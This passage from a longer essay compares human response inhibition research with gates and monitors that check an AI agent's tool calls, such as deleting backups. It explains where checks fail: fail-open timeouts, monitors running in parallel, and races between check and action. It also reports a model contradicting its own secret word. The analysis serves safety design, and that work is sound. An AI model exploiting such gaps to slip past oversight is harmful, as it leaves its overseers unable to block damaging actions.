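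The race model offers a simple explanation for the limit of 200 milliseconds, which is close to the usual stopping time. If stopping takes about that long, a signal that comes less than 200 milliseconds before the movement is too late to prevent it. If this is right, the readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to act, and the point of no return is just the last moment at which a signal can still stop the movement.

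This experiment shows that people can veto an action they chose themselves after their brain has begun preparing it. But the computer determined when the action became inappropriate and signalled this with a red light, so the players only had to stop. In that respect the experiment is quite a good model of a gate, which also blocks what somebody else has decided to forbid.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against using predictions like these to trigger a person's critical actions early. Doing so could speed up braking, for instance, but it would also take away time the person might have used to change their mind.

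### Trouble with the race model

The race model has influenced thousands of experiments, but its second independence assumption often fails. In the worked example, with a stop delay of 100 milliseconds, only very fast responses should escape being stopped. These failed stops should average about 280 milliseconds, compared with 500 for ordinary responses. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) compared each failed stop with the ordinary response just before it, using data from 675 people in 14 datasets. When the delay was under 200 milliseconds, the failed stops were on average slower than the ordinary responses.

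Neither an independent race nor trigger failures can produce this result. Trigger failures would make failed stops as slow as ordinary responses but no slower. The stop signal must have slowed or impaired the go process without stopping it. The effect was statistically significant in the combined data but in few of the 25 experimental conditions separately, partly because failures at short delays are rare. Just over half of the stop trials had a delay of 200 milliseconds or less, and leaving out delays below 200 milliseconds gave significantly shorter stopping times in 24 of the 25 conditions.

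Other evidence suggests that the race model is violated in some cases but not others. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* examined 8,464 participants in a large study of adolescent development. On average, the responses they failed to stop were faster than their ordinary responses (456 milliseconds against 543), as the model predicts. The order was reversed for 6.2% of participants, and this check detects only severe violations. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* cites a recent study by Doekemeijer and others that found no violations, and suggests that violations may depend on how complex the stopping task is.

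Task difficulty does seem to matter. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, 32 people compared numbers. Responses that people failed to stop were 62 milliseconds faster than ordinary responses for the easiest comparisons, but only 21 milliseconds faster for the hardest, which was not a significant difference. In *Executive Control of Actions Across Time and Space*, Verbruggen (2016) also reports that going and stopping depended strongly on each other when he and his colleagues varied task difficulty. He concludes that control emerges from processes that compete and interact, not from an independent system that oversees the rest.

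Gronau, Hinder and colleagues write in *A unified account of simple and response-selective inhibition* that the simple race model of 1984 also cannot explain how people cancel one component of an action while continuing with another. A gate can do this routinely, for example by blocking one deletion while letting the agent go on sorting folders.

These findings are compatible with people being able to cancel actions, but they make the human veto look less like a separate device that cuts off a finished output. If a stop signal can slow an action that it fails to stop, then stopping affects the process that produces the action, much as the supervisor in Norman and Shallice's theory changes the strength of a schema.

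### Making the action wait

Engineers usually place a gate in series with the agent, so each call waits until the gate has checked it. If the agent tries to delete a backup, the backup is as safe during a 50-millisecond check as during a five-minute one, because the deletion cannot start until the check ends. The race formula therefore does not apply here, and the chance that a forbidden call goes through depends on whether the rule and the facts it uses are correct.

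These checks slow the agent down. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the job finishes 50 seconds later. If a person has to approve 12 of those calls and takes five minutes over each, the job takes another hour. That might be fine for an agent that tidies storage overnight, but not for one that handles emergency phone calls.

The two arrangements also have opposite defaults. A person whose stop process never starts, which is called a trigger failure, will press the key. If a gate in series crashes, the call doesn't run, provided the engineers have made it require the gate's permission, so the equivalent failure interrupts the agent's work.

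Some ways of building a gate give up this advantage:

| Arrangement | If the check is slow | If the check never starts |
|---|---|---|
| A person cancelling a key press | The person may press the key | The person presses the key |
| A gate in series | The call runs late | The call does not run |
| A gate that lets calls through after a time limit | The call may run unchecked | The call runs unchecked |
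| A monitor that runs alongside the agent | The call may finish first | The call runs unchecked |

Engineers might add a time limit so that a faulty gate cannot halt the company's work. But if calls go through after two seconds without an answer, any check that takes longer will finish too late to block its call. Refusing the call when time runs out avoids this but causes more false blocks.

### When the race comes back

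A monitor that runs alongside the agent lets calls proceed while it examines them, which avoids most of the delay. Like a person in the stop-signal task, it must then cancel an action before the action finishes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Suppose it appeared in the agent's log after two seconds, and someone watching the log needed ten more to understand it and cancel. They would have been three seconds too late. A program that needed only three seconds could have cancelled the deletion four seconds before it finished, if the storage provider allowed anyone to interrupt a deletion and the data was still recoverable by then.

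The same monitor might stop the deletion of a large folder but not a small one, because deleting the small one takes less time. A small folder can matter just as much, since a file of passwords takes up almost no space.

Streamed output is another case, because many AI systems show an answer to the user piece by piece as they produce it. A monitor that detects a confidential price mid-sentence can stop the rest of the answer, but the user may already have read the price. The designer can put the check back in series, so that the user sees each sentence only after the monitor has approved it. If sentences reveal a secret only when read together, the system has to hold the whole answer.

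Once an action has left the gate's control, any attempt to cancel it is a race, even if the gate was in series. An email may reach the recipient before anyone can recall it. If a recycle bin keeps deleted folders for thirty days, the company still has to restore them in time, but it has a month to do so.

A gate in series is also vulnerable to a less obvious race, in which conditions change between the check and the action. The gate might confirm that a second copy of the backup exists, only for another program to delete that copy before the agent's deletion runs. Both deletions would have passed the check, but no copy would be left. To prevent this, the gate has to lock the second copy until the agent's deletion has finished.

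### Rereading before sending

People sometimes check an action before starting it instead of relying on a last-moment stop. For example, someone might write an angry email, reread it and then delete it. The email stays unsent however long they take to reread it, so there is no race between stopping and sending. This is much closer to a gate than anything in the stop-signal task.

Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about this kind of checking, because researchers design the task to prevent it. People who expect a stop signal tend to slow down to wait for it. In the worked example, someone who slowed their average go time from 500 to 600 milliseconds would cut their failures to stop at a delay of 280 milliseconds from 50% to 16%, without stopping any faster. Waiting makes estimates of the stopping time less reliable, so Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues recommend telling participants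 not to wait, and using stop signals on only 25% of trials so that waiting rarely helps.

However, people may slow down without waiting for a check. Verbruggen describes the slowing as an adjustment to the processes that detect signals and select actions, which trades some speed for a better chance of stopping. He and his colleagues found similar adjustments when people occasionally had to make an extra response instead of stopping. This suggests general preparation for something unexpected, rather than a separate check that holds each action until it is approved.

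Rereading is therefore the better example for premise 3, but a person who rereads an email usually knows only what they knew when they wrote it. An employee who asks the IT department to delete an old folder they think is useless will probably still think so on a second reading, and send the email. A good gate avoids this weakness by checking something the employee never looked up, such as whether a second copy of the folder exists.

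## Whether human suppression is separate and whether it is learned

Someone who rereads an email before sending it checks it with the same mind that wrote it. Premise 2 of the analogy argument says that the human executive is separate from the processes that produce actions, as a gate is separate from its agent. One part of a system can be separate from the rest in at least three ways:

- in function, if it does a job of its own and can do it well or badly regardless of how the rest is working;
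- in location, if it has its own place in the brain or runs as its own program;
- in origin, if it came about without the training that shaped what it controls.

A gate around the storage agent is separate in function, location and origin, because it only checks calls, runs outside the language model, and follows rules that a person wrote. A learned guard can also be separate in function and location, but it is barely separate in origin if it was trained on much the same text as the agent.

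People who want a "non-learned" layer may mean that a person wrote its rules, or only that it does not change while running. A gate fits both meanings, and a learned guard fits the second once its makers stop training it.

### Whether inhibition is an ability of its own

Psychologists often test whether a mental function is separate by comparing people's scores across tasks. If inhibition is a distinct ability, people who do well on one inhibition task should tend to do well on others, and their inhibition scores should correlate less with their scores on tasks that test other kinds of control.

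One task per ability is not enough to test whether suppression is separate, because a score on the Stroop task also depends on how quickly someone recognises colours and speaks. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, therefore gave 137 college students three tasks for each of three functions, and used statistics to extract what the three tasks for each function had in common.

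| Function | What the three tasks required |
|---|---|
| Inhibition: overriding a dominant response | Naming ink colours in the Stroop task; cancelling a response after a stop signal; looking away from a sudden flash |
| Shifting: switching between tasks | Alternating between adding and subtracting 3; between classifying numbers and letters; between large shapes and the small shapes that make them up |
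| Updating: replacing what is in working memory | Remembering the latest word in each of several categories; the last few letters of a series; keeping track of tones |

A correlation of 1 between two functions would mean that their tasks measured the same ability, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the abilities were unrelated. Inhibition correlated at .42 with shifting and .63 with updating. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (.09 to .76 and .30 to .96), but neither included 1, so Miyake and colleagues concluded that the functions are related but distinct. The evidence separating inhibition from updating was weak, because treating them as one ability worsened the model's fit by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for significance.

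They also studied random generation, the task in which Cooper's participants seemed to rely on memory at least as much as on inhibition, and found that performance was related to both inhibition and updating.

Friedman and Miyake later added a common factor to the model that contributed to all nine tasks. Shifting and updating each kept a factor of their own, but inhibition did not. According to *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, the common factor fully accounted for differences between people in inhibition in two independent samples. Friedman and Miyake think this factor is the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to bias other processes, which is close to Norman and Shallice's supervisor and unlike a gate. On this view, an employee who protects the backup does so mainly by remembering, while clearing space, that the company must not lose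 its data.

Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026), in *Miyake Revisited*, mention the possibility that the common factor is simply inhibition, since most control tasks require people to suppress something. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* argues that it reflects only how fast people take in information.

Demeyer and colleagues also repeated the original study with 247 young adults and a similar set of tasks, replacing the stop-signal task with a go/no-go task. They preferred the model with three related functions. But each of their inhibition tasks correlated more strongly with a task from another group than with either of the other inhibition tasks:

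| Inhibition task | Highest correlation with another inhibition task | Highest correlation with a different kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from a flash | .13 (go/no-go) | .22 (2-back, an updating task) |
| Go/no-go | .13 (looking away from a flash) | .17 (remembering recent letters, an updating task) |
| Stroop | .10 (looking away from a flash) | .17 (numbers and letters, a shifting task) |

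The 2026 data also don't rule out a single ability. Miyake and colleagues rejected the single-ability model because it fitted their data worse by 15.88, more than the 7.81 needed to reject it. In the 2026 data, the difference is only 5.43.

Noisy measurements could explain some of these low correlations. The Stroop scores in the 2026 study had a reliability of only .20, where 1 is perfect, and scores that unreliable can't predict performance on other tasks well. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of another study. *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?* gave 11 inhibition tasks to younger and older adults. The scores were reliable, but people who did well on one task were only slightly more likely to do well on another. Older adults were worse than younger ones at holding back dominant responses but better at ignoring distracting information. The encyclopedia's phrase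 "irrelevant information and inappropriate actions" may therefore combine two abilities that age differently.

In *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues review many such studies and find that correlations between inhibition measures are often close to zero. Almost everyone shows the Stroop effect, but someone who is unusually bad at the Stroop task is not necessarily bad at other inhibition tasks.

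However, people might share a separate stopping mechanism that varies too little between them for these studies to detect. Suppose every car in a fleet has identical brakes, and stopping distances vary only because some drivers notice hazards sooner. A statistician who had only the stopping distances would find a factor for alertness but none for brakes, even though the brakes are a separate mechanism.

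Even a clear inhibition factor would not have established premise 2. These studies compare inhibition with other kinds of control, whereas the premise is about whether inhibition is separate from the processes that produce actions. The failures of the race model are more relevant, because they suggest that stopping interacts with the action being stopped.

### The dispute over a stopping circuit

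The case for a separate human brake looks most promising when it is based on location in the brain. Aron, Robbins and Poldrack (2014), in *Inhibition and the right inferior frontal cortex*, propose that a region towards the lower side of the right frontal lobe acts as a brake on actions, applied fully or partially in response to external signals or a person's own goals. *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* outlines the wider circuit, in which this region and a nearby motor area send a stop command to structures deep in the brain. These structures, which include the subthalamic nucleus, then suppress output from the motor cortex.

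Some of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Aron and his colleagues found that damage to the right frontal region affected how quickly patients could stop, while damage on the left did not. *Right inferior frontal cortex* (Aron, Robbins and Poldrack, 2014), a reply to critics, also cites a study in which patients had to respond to every digit except 3. Six patients had damage overlapping the proposed brake, and four of them wrongly responded to the 3 at least 60% of the time. Two of these patients still had the problem when the researchers retested them years later. It disappeared when the patients had to respond only to the rare 3, which suggests that they could notice the digit but had trouble holding back.

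*Ten years of inhibition revisited* (Swick and Chatham, 2014) cites patients with left-sided brain damage who had trouble withholding responses, especially when they rarely had to withhold one. It also cites a study that failed to reproduce the effect of right-sided damage on stopping. Aron and colleagues respond that the study included only five patients with right frontal damage, but they concede that three of these had damage to the critical region and stopped normally.

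The dispute also concerns a task in which a signal means "respond twice" instead of "stop". The right frontal region became active in this task too, although nobody had to stop. Aron and colleagues replied that rare signals trigger the brake automatically, and that people's first response was slower after the signal. But the region was also active on trials without any slowing. They suggested that the brake might have come on without slowing the response. Swick and Chatham objected that a theory that allows undetectable braking may be impossible to refute.

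That objection is partly convincing. Aron and colleagues did say they would change their minds if a study showed that disrupting the region impairs the detection of signals but leaves stopping intact. Swick and Chatham doubt that anyone could run such a study cleanly, because even tasks that never require stopping might involve some inhibition.

Hampshire and Sharp (2015), in *Contrasting network and modular perspectives on inhibitory control*, argue against a dedicated region for inhibition. They see stopping as one use of general networks that link the frontal and parietal lobes and support many kinds of control. They propose that these networks adjust local competition throughout the cortex, in which active groups of brain cells inhibit their neighbours. If so, suppression happens wherever alternatives compete, much as schemas inhibit one another in contention scheduling. Aron and colleagues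 reply that they never claimed an isolated module. Their 2004 statement that inhibition is localised to the right-hemisphere region "alone" meant alone among prefrontal areas, and they expected that region to work within a larger network.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* links dependable stopping to a fast route from the prefrontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, which fits the idea of a specific circuit. *Frontal and Parietal Activities Associated With Different Inhibitory Processes* found activity in the right frontal region when people suppressed an ongoing response, but on the left side when they resisted distraction or overrode a dominant response. However, the work on bilateral circuits cites patients whose left hemisphere compensated for damage on the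 right, and *Effective connectivity analysis of response inhibition functional network* notes that the active frontal areas seem to vary with the task. An exploratory study of adolescents, *Brain Activity During the Gradual‐Onset Continuous Performance Task in Adolescents*, found activity across frontal, parietal and occipital areas on both sides.

Brain scans cannot show which of the active areas stop an action. Stimulating the brain is a better test of cause, and *Stimulation success!?* reports that people were better at stopping after magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex. But the same improvement could occur whether the stimulated area is dedicated to stopping or part of a general network that stopping relies on.

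Wessel and Anderson, in *Neural mechanisms of domain-general inhibitory control*, write that many theories assume one kind of inhibition for everything from actions to memories, while most neuroscientists study the inhibition of each separately. The mechanism that stops a finger movement may have little to do with resisting a bad plan.

Even if Aron and colleagues are right, the brake they describe does less than a gate. It can slow or stop an action, but something else, which they think may be a different part of the prefrontal cortex, has to detect the reason for stopping. A gate both contains the rule and blocks the action. Engineers also put a gate in a separate program so that the agent cannot tamper with it, as the reference monitor requires. The human brake has no such protection because it depends partly on the person's own goals, so an employee who has decided that the folder is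 rubbish has no reason to apply it.

### Stopping as a learned response

A gate counts as "non-learned" because of its origin, and human suppression seems to have a quite different origin. Verbruggen and colleagues complain that psychologists have replaced one homunculus with many specialised ones, such as "inhibition" and "updating", without explaining how they work. They instead try to explain control using three ordinary processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out.

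In their example, a person looks at crisps and a carrot. Evidence about what is there builds up until the person recognises the food. Evidence then builds up in the same way for eating the crisps, eating the carrot and not eating, and the person does whichever reaches a threshold first. The same process produces both eating and restraint, so no separate part blocks eating the crisps.

This does not explain what favours one option over another. Verbruggen and colleagues admit that "there is still a homunculus lurking" in models like theirs, because the researcher sets up the connections that make a model do its task. They answer that people get these settings from rules and build new rules out of old ones. For example, a reader told to tap their right foot at every letter x on a page could do so immediately, even if they had never done it before, because they have tapped a foot to music and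 searched a page for a word.

With practice, people may no longer need to apply the rule deliberately. Frederick Verbruggen and Gordon Logan had people stop whenever particular items appeared, then later asked them to respond to the same items. People responded more slowly to those items than to others, and even a single earlier stop slowed them somewhat. Verbruggen and Logan concluded that seeing the item brought back the memory of stopping, which then suppressed the response automatically.

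They also put the word "STOP" inside the signal to respond and told people to ignore it. The word interfered with responding in tasks where people sometimes had to stop, but not where they could always respond. So the effect was not fixed, since an irrelevant cue could trigger it only when people were prepared to stop.

Preparation can also make the wrong action automatic. Ian McLaren, one of Verbruggen's co-authors, was cycling towards a side road that a waiting driver also wanted to enter. When he signalled with his arm, the driver immediately turned and knocked him off his bike. Verbruggen and colleagues think the driver was so ready to turn that the signal triggered the turn. That is only a guess about one driver, but it illustrates how a learned system can respond to a warning with the action it should prevent.

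An employee whose manager once told them off for deleting an archive might hesitate over every folder called "archive" without deciding to. This could save a backup but also leave many unneeded files on the disk. Learned suppression also blocks some appropriate actions, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

Verbruggen cites reviews combining many studies, which found that training people to stop in response to pictures or other cues can influence how much they eat or drink. This is further evidence that experience shapes suppression, but it doesn't show that people learn the ability to stop, because a learned cue could be triggering an ability they were born with.

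### Models that learn when to use control

Computer models show how a controller could develop through training, without a designer writing its rules. Verbruggen describes a model, with a part based on the prefrontal cortex, that had to respond to objects differing in features such as colour and shape. Only one feature mattered during each block of trials. During training, the prefrontal part developed a stable pattern of activity for "colour" in general, even though the particular colours kept changing. That pattern gave extra support to colour in the rest of the model, so colour outweighed the other features and determined the response.

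Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank's model addresses a related problem, how a system learns what to keep in working memory and when to replace it. In one task, the model receives a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, it must respond when X follows A, and if the last digit was 2, it must respond when Y follows B. The model therefore has to keep the digit in memory for a long time while repeatedly replacing the letters.

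In the model, the prefrontal cortex holds information and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a gate. The old information stays until the gate opens and new information replaces it. At first the model hasn't learned when to open the gate. A learning signal based on the brain chemical dopamine strengthens the settings that lead to reward and weakens those that lead to less reward than expected. Eventually the model stores a digit when one appears and keeps it while letters follow.

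In both models, the controlling part has a separate function, and the designers also gave it a separate location. But it learns from the same tasks as the parts it controls, so it has no separate origin. The models show that control can develop this way, but they don't show that it does in people. The designers also chose the overall structure by hand, including the existence of a switch.

### How children acquire control

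Young children rely heavily on what Verbruggen calls "external controllers", such as parents and teachers. They gradually shift from reacting to problems to preparing for them, and from following other people's directions to directing themselves. They also start to apply general rules instead of learning about each object separately. Verbruggen suggests that they do this by finding that similar situations require similar responses. By adulthood, most people have learned what their society expects them to hold back.

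The functions that Miyake and colleagues distinguished in students also seem less distinct in young children. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of 46 samples, with 9,756 people in all, in *The unity and diversity of executive functions*. They found that the studies supported inconsistent models at different ages, and that the models researchers most often accepted for preschool children had only one or two factors. Inhibition may therefore become more distinct as children grow up, though young children are also hard to test.

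Executive function can be highly heritable and still depend on learning. *GenomicSEM Modelling of Diverse Executive Function GWAS Improves Gene Discovery* (Perry, Chevalier and Luciano, 2025) cites several twin studies in which genes accounted for essentially all the differences between adolescents in general executive function. But heritability describes why people in a particular group differ, not how they acquire an ability. If every child in a school had identical reading lessons, genes might explain most of the differences in how well they read, even though none of them could read without lessons. The twin studies suggest that people inherit much of what makes control easy or hard for them, but not that anyone is born knowing which actions to suppress, such as deleting a backup.

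A parent is a better human model for a gate than the central executive. A parent who holds a toddler's hand at the kerb is separate from the toddler in function and location, has learned from different experiences, and blocks the action whatever the toddler wants. Laws and locked medicine cabinets similarly restrict adults. But parents hope the child will eventually stop at the kerb alone, and most of them explain, praise and scold to teach this, whereas a gate that only blocks actions doesn't teach the agent anything.

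### Suppression that nobody has to learn

Some human suppression is built in. When a person swallows, circuits in the brainstem briefly stop their breathing, which helps keep food and drink out of the lungs. Newborn babies do this without practice. The reflex works much like a gate with one fixed rule, "no breathing in during a swallow", although the breathing it interrupts is also unlearned.

Freezing is another candidate. Many animals, and sometimes people, stop moving when they detect a threat. The reaction itself needs no training, but experience often determines what triggers it, as when a rat learns to freeze at a tone that comes before a shock. Surprise may work similarly. Aron and colleagues think that unexpected events can engage the same brake as a stop signal, so a loud bang might make the employee's finger pause over the delete key, whether or not the folder contained anything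 worth keeping.

These examples offer limited support for fixed suppression. The danger in swallowing is always the same and easy to detect, so one rule can handle it for a lifetime. No comparable rule could identify the only copy of a company's customer records. The examples also differ greatly from Baddeley's central executive, which people need most in unfamiliar situations.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in part. Suppression is somewhat separate in function, since people can be good at one kind and bad at another, but researchers have not isolated a general ability to suppress. A stopping circuit with its own location is plausible but disputed. A separate origin has the least support, at least for the kind of suppression that matters at work. People may be born with some of the mechanisms for stopping, but they learn what to stop and when from the same experience that gave them their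 habits. The human case gives no reason to think that a supervisor should be non-learned.

### Fixed rules for a fallible agent

Someone who wants a fixed blocking layer could accept all of this and argue that, because human control is learned and often fails, engineers should perhaps build something better. This is reasonable, but the human executive then serves as a warning instead of a model, and the argument has to be justified on engineering grounds.

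In engineering, it is useful for a guard to have a different origin from the agent it checks, because two systems with the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful deletions in every 10,000 calls, and a learned guard misses 5% of harmful deletions overall. If the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, 0.5 harmful deletions will get through on average. But if both learned that large, old folders are usually rubbish, the guard will do worst on the deletions the agent gets wrong. If it misses half of those, 5 will get through.

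Writing the rules by hand removes this link, though it can leave others. For example, if the gate and the agent rely on the same outdated record of copies, both will treat a harmful deletion as safe.

A fixed rule also lacks much of what makes human control useful. An employee who nearly deletes a backup will probably be more careful afterwards, even with folders that look nothing like the first one, whereas a gate that blocks the same mistake gets no better at detecting different ones. A fixed rule can also go out of date. If the company moves all its backup copies onto one storage volume, a rule that only counts copies will keep approving deletions, even though a single fault could now destroy every remaining copy.

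A learned guard might adapt to such changes, but if it keeps training on the decisions of a reviewer who approves nearly everything, it will learn to do the same. People can make a similar mistake after breaking a rule several times without bad consequences. A hand-written limit on deletions doesn't change, even after a thousand harmless requests.

Companies can recover some of the benefits of learning by having people revise the rules between tasks. A company that discovers all its copies were on the same volume could require the second copy to be on a different volume. This is slower than an employee learning from a near miss, and usually nobody thinks of the change until after an incident. But people can read the new rule and test it on old requests before it applies to the agent.

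## Filtering information and coordinating subsystems

Better rules change which actions a gate blocks, but the gate can still only allow or block actions. Baddeley's central executive also coordinates separate tasks and keeps irrelevant information from taking up attention. Premise 4 of the analogy argument is that a learned agent lacks an equivalent of the executive. If the agent lacks coordination or filtering, a gate would not supply either.

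### Doing two things at once

Much of the evidence that people have a separate ability to coordinate tasks comes from studies of patients with Alzheimer's disease. In 1986 Baddeley, Logie and three colleagues asked patients, healthy older adults and younger adults to repeat strings of digits while keeping a stylus on a moving target on a computer screen. The tasks hardly competed for the same senses or movements, because people heard and spoke the digits but followed the target by eye and hand.

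To find each person's limit on each task alone, the researchers lengthened the strings until the person could no longer recall them, and identified the fastest speed at which the person could stay on the target about 70% of the time. Everyone then did both tasks together at their own limits. Logie reports that healthy adults kept about 80 to 85% of their single-task performance, and that the older group did as well as the younger one. The patients' performance dropped by around 40%.

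The individual limits make this comparison fair. If everyone had to recall six digits, a patient who could manage only five would do badly with or without the moving target. When each person starts from their own limit, any extra loss among the patients must come from combining the tasks.

Healthy adults' performance fell by only 15 to 20% when they did the two tasks together. If both tasks drew on a single pool of attention, and each used most of it when set at the person's limit, the loss should have been far larger.

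A damaged brain may have particular difficulty with anything hard, and two tasks are harder than one. Logie, Cocchini and colleagues tested this alternative explanation in *Is There a Specific Executive Capacity for Dual Task Coordination?*, which reports three experiments with eight people in each group. In the first, they compared tasks at each person's limit with much easier versions, in which the target moved at half the speed and the strings were two digits shorter.

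| Group | Average loss from combining tasks at their limits | Average loss from combining easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Healthy older adults | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| People with Alzheimer's disease | 17.9% | 12.3% |

So the patients had trouble combining even two easy tasks. In the second experiment, people did one task at a time, at levels from well below their limit to well above it. Between the slowest and fastest targets, time on target fell by 57 percentage points for patients and 64 for healthy older adults, so difficulty alone did not affect the patients more. The third experiment held one task at the person's limit and varied the other. Combining the tasks again hurt the patients' performance more than the healthy adults', but this difference did not grow as the tasks got harder.

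The groups were small, and the patients' losses were well below the 40% reported in 1986 and appeared mainly in tracking. Logie and colleagues suggest that patients may have protected their digit recall because the experimenter could hear those mistakes, whereas a computer recorded the tracking. If so, the patients could still decide which of two tasks mattered more, which is a kind of executive control.

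Logie and his colleagues concluded in 2004 that healthy people have a specific resource for coordinating two tasks. By 2016 Logie preferred an explanation without a coordinator. Digit recall and tracking use largely different brain networks, which can run in parallel. Alzheimer's disease damages the white matter that connects brain areas, so each network might still work alone but fail when running alongside another. This could also explain why patients have particular trouble remembering which colour went with which shape, even after accounting for how well they remember colours and shapes separately.

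Software engineers can coordinate jobs with a scheduler or separate them so that they don't need one. Suppose one agent is tidying a company's storage while another moves files to a new server. A scheduler could make the clean-up wait until the move has finished, or the engineers could give each agent its own folders. A gate might stop one agent from deleting a file that the other is copying, but it would not set the order of the jobs.

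### Choosing what to keep in mind

In the latest version of Baddeley's theory, the executive filters information by changing what is in the awareness buffer. According to Allen and colleagues, information that leaves the buffer can remain latent and come back when the person needs it. An employee might stop thinking about the customer records while sorting holiday photos, then think of them again when they reach the backup folder.

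Researchers study this with prioritisation experiments, in which people learn that some items are worth more than others, then look at a set of coloured shapes and try to remember each shape's colour. They remember the valuable items better and the rest worse, with no change in overall performance. The effect shrinks when people also do a task that occupies the executive, which suggests that favouring the valuable items requires executive control. When items appear in sequence, people also tend to remember the last one well, even when the executive is occupied, so some information seems to stay in mind without the executive's help.

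Overall performance doesn't change, so prioritising one thing makes performance on others worse. If a manager tells an employee to look out for customer records, the employee may be more likely to spot the backup but also to miss an important contract in the next folder. A gate's rules don't compete in this way, since adding a rule about contracts doesn't make the rule about backups less reliable.

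The human filter also lets in some distractions. People sometimes include a distracting item in their answers when it belongs to the same category as the items they are trying to remember. Researchers have found prioritisation effects with words, touch, and combinations of sights with sounds or smells, and in children, young adults and older adults. But these studies tested people's memory, not their ability to decide whether an action is appropriate.

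### Outdated information in language models

An agent on a long task has a similar problem with its context, the text its language model can read when producing the next output. Early in the clean-up, the context might include a record that the backup has a second copy on another disk. Later, it might also include a record that someone has removed that copy. Both records are about the same folder, and the agent needs to use the later one.

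In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They gave models a long list of categories paired with words, such as "visual art: Pollock", followed later by "visual art: Basquiat" and then "visual art: seascape". Updates for 46 categories appeared in mixed order, and the model had to report the last word for each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. With 400 updates per category, the list had 18,400 entries, all but 46 of them out of date.

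The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models began with perfect scores. At 400 updates, the large models were still fairly accurate, but all except one of the medium-sized models scored zero. Larger models were less affected by the interference, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

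When models made errors, they tended at first to give a word from just before the correct one. As updates accumulated, they gave much older words, and eventually words that had never appeared in the list.

The number of categories the model had to track mattered more than the length of the list. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and varied the number of categories. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with 46. An agent tracking two folders might therefore do well, while the same agent tracking dozens might confuse old records with new ones.

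Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the remaining errors clustered around words from just before the instruction. Models that reasoned before answering generally did no better than similar models that didn't. When asked, models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the list, but they still gave the wrong word.

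Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a made-up exchange into the list, in which a user asked for the current words, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. However, the method works by reducing the influence of everything before the break, including anything the agent still needs. A storage agent might stop confusing old and new records of its copies, but also lose track of an earlier request to keep a folder.

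Wang and Sun cite psychology experiments in which people's recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, and conclude that language models lack the top-down control that people have. Their results support the weaker conclusion that the models' control became unreliable under load, as the human executive does, though in a different pattern. The models filtered out old words successfully when there were few of them, and Wang and Sun call the models' attention mechanism a "quasi-executive filter". Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that the models had no equivalent of the human executive. Wang and Sun finished testing on 5 May 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are not a good guide to how many updates a current model can handle.

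A short program could do the task perfectly by storing one word for each category, overwriting it at every update, and then passing the model 46 lines instead of 18,400. Engineers could do the same with the records of the company's copies. Such a program is fixed, hand-written software that performs an executive function, but it filters what enters the model's context, whereas a gate checks the model's actions.

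The program succeeds because a simple rule defines what is out of date. The lawyer's email about "the Henderson years" is harder to filter. A later email about lunch wouldn't replace it, and a program couldn't use dates to determine which of the two the storage agent needs. That requires judging relevance, and a learned component that does so could drop the message the agent needs.

### Borrowing the executive's name or its work

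Some designers have modeled an agent's memory on the central executive. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) begins with a game in which an assistant secretly picks a word and a user guesses its letters. Chat systems usually discard the model's hidden reasoning after each turn, including the secret word. In a November 2025 test, Gemini 3 picked "GALAXY" and then told the user that the word contained no A, because by then it was reasoning about "JUNGLE".

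A better model would not solve this by itself. If the conversation so far fits both words, a model that can read only the conversation receives the same input whichever word it picked earlier, so it cannot answer correctly in both cases. Similarly, if the storage agent decided in its hidden reasoning to look for copies before deleting anything, and the system discarded that reasoning, the decision would not affect its later choices.

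Baldelli and colleagues gave agents private notes with three sections: goals and plans, facts, and current inferences. They modelled the goals section partly on Baddeley's central executive, but it is a labelled memory, not a controller. In one Hangman game, it contained a reminder to host the game and keep track of lives and guesses. In a game where the agent played a patient with a secret illness, the goals section was empty and the illness was listed under facts.

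The control came from elsewhere. The language model determined what to write, and one of two arrangements determined when to write it. In the first, the agent chose when to update its notes. In the second, a fixed program took it through the same steps every turn, including an update. Baldelli and colleagues then asked the agent to reveal its secret and, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the secret was each of five possible answers. The agent passed if it confirmed only the answer it had revealed. These are the pass rates over 50 games each, for agents that rewrote the whole page at each update:

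| Model and game | No private notes | Agent chooses when to update | Program requires updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, Hangman | 12% | 72% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, illness | 26% | 50% | 96% |
| Qwen3 235B, Hangman | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B, illness | 14% | 26% | 56% |

The fixed steps usually worked better, although a smaller model sometimes did better when it could choose for itself. This is fairly good evidence that hand-written software can help control a learned agent. But the software helped by making the agent keep its notes up to date, and did not block any actions.

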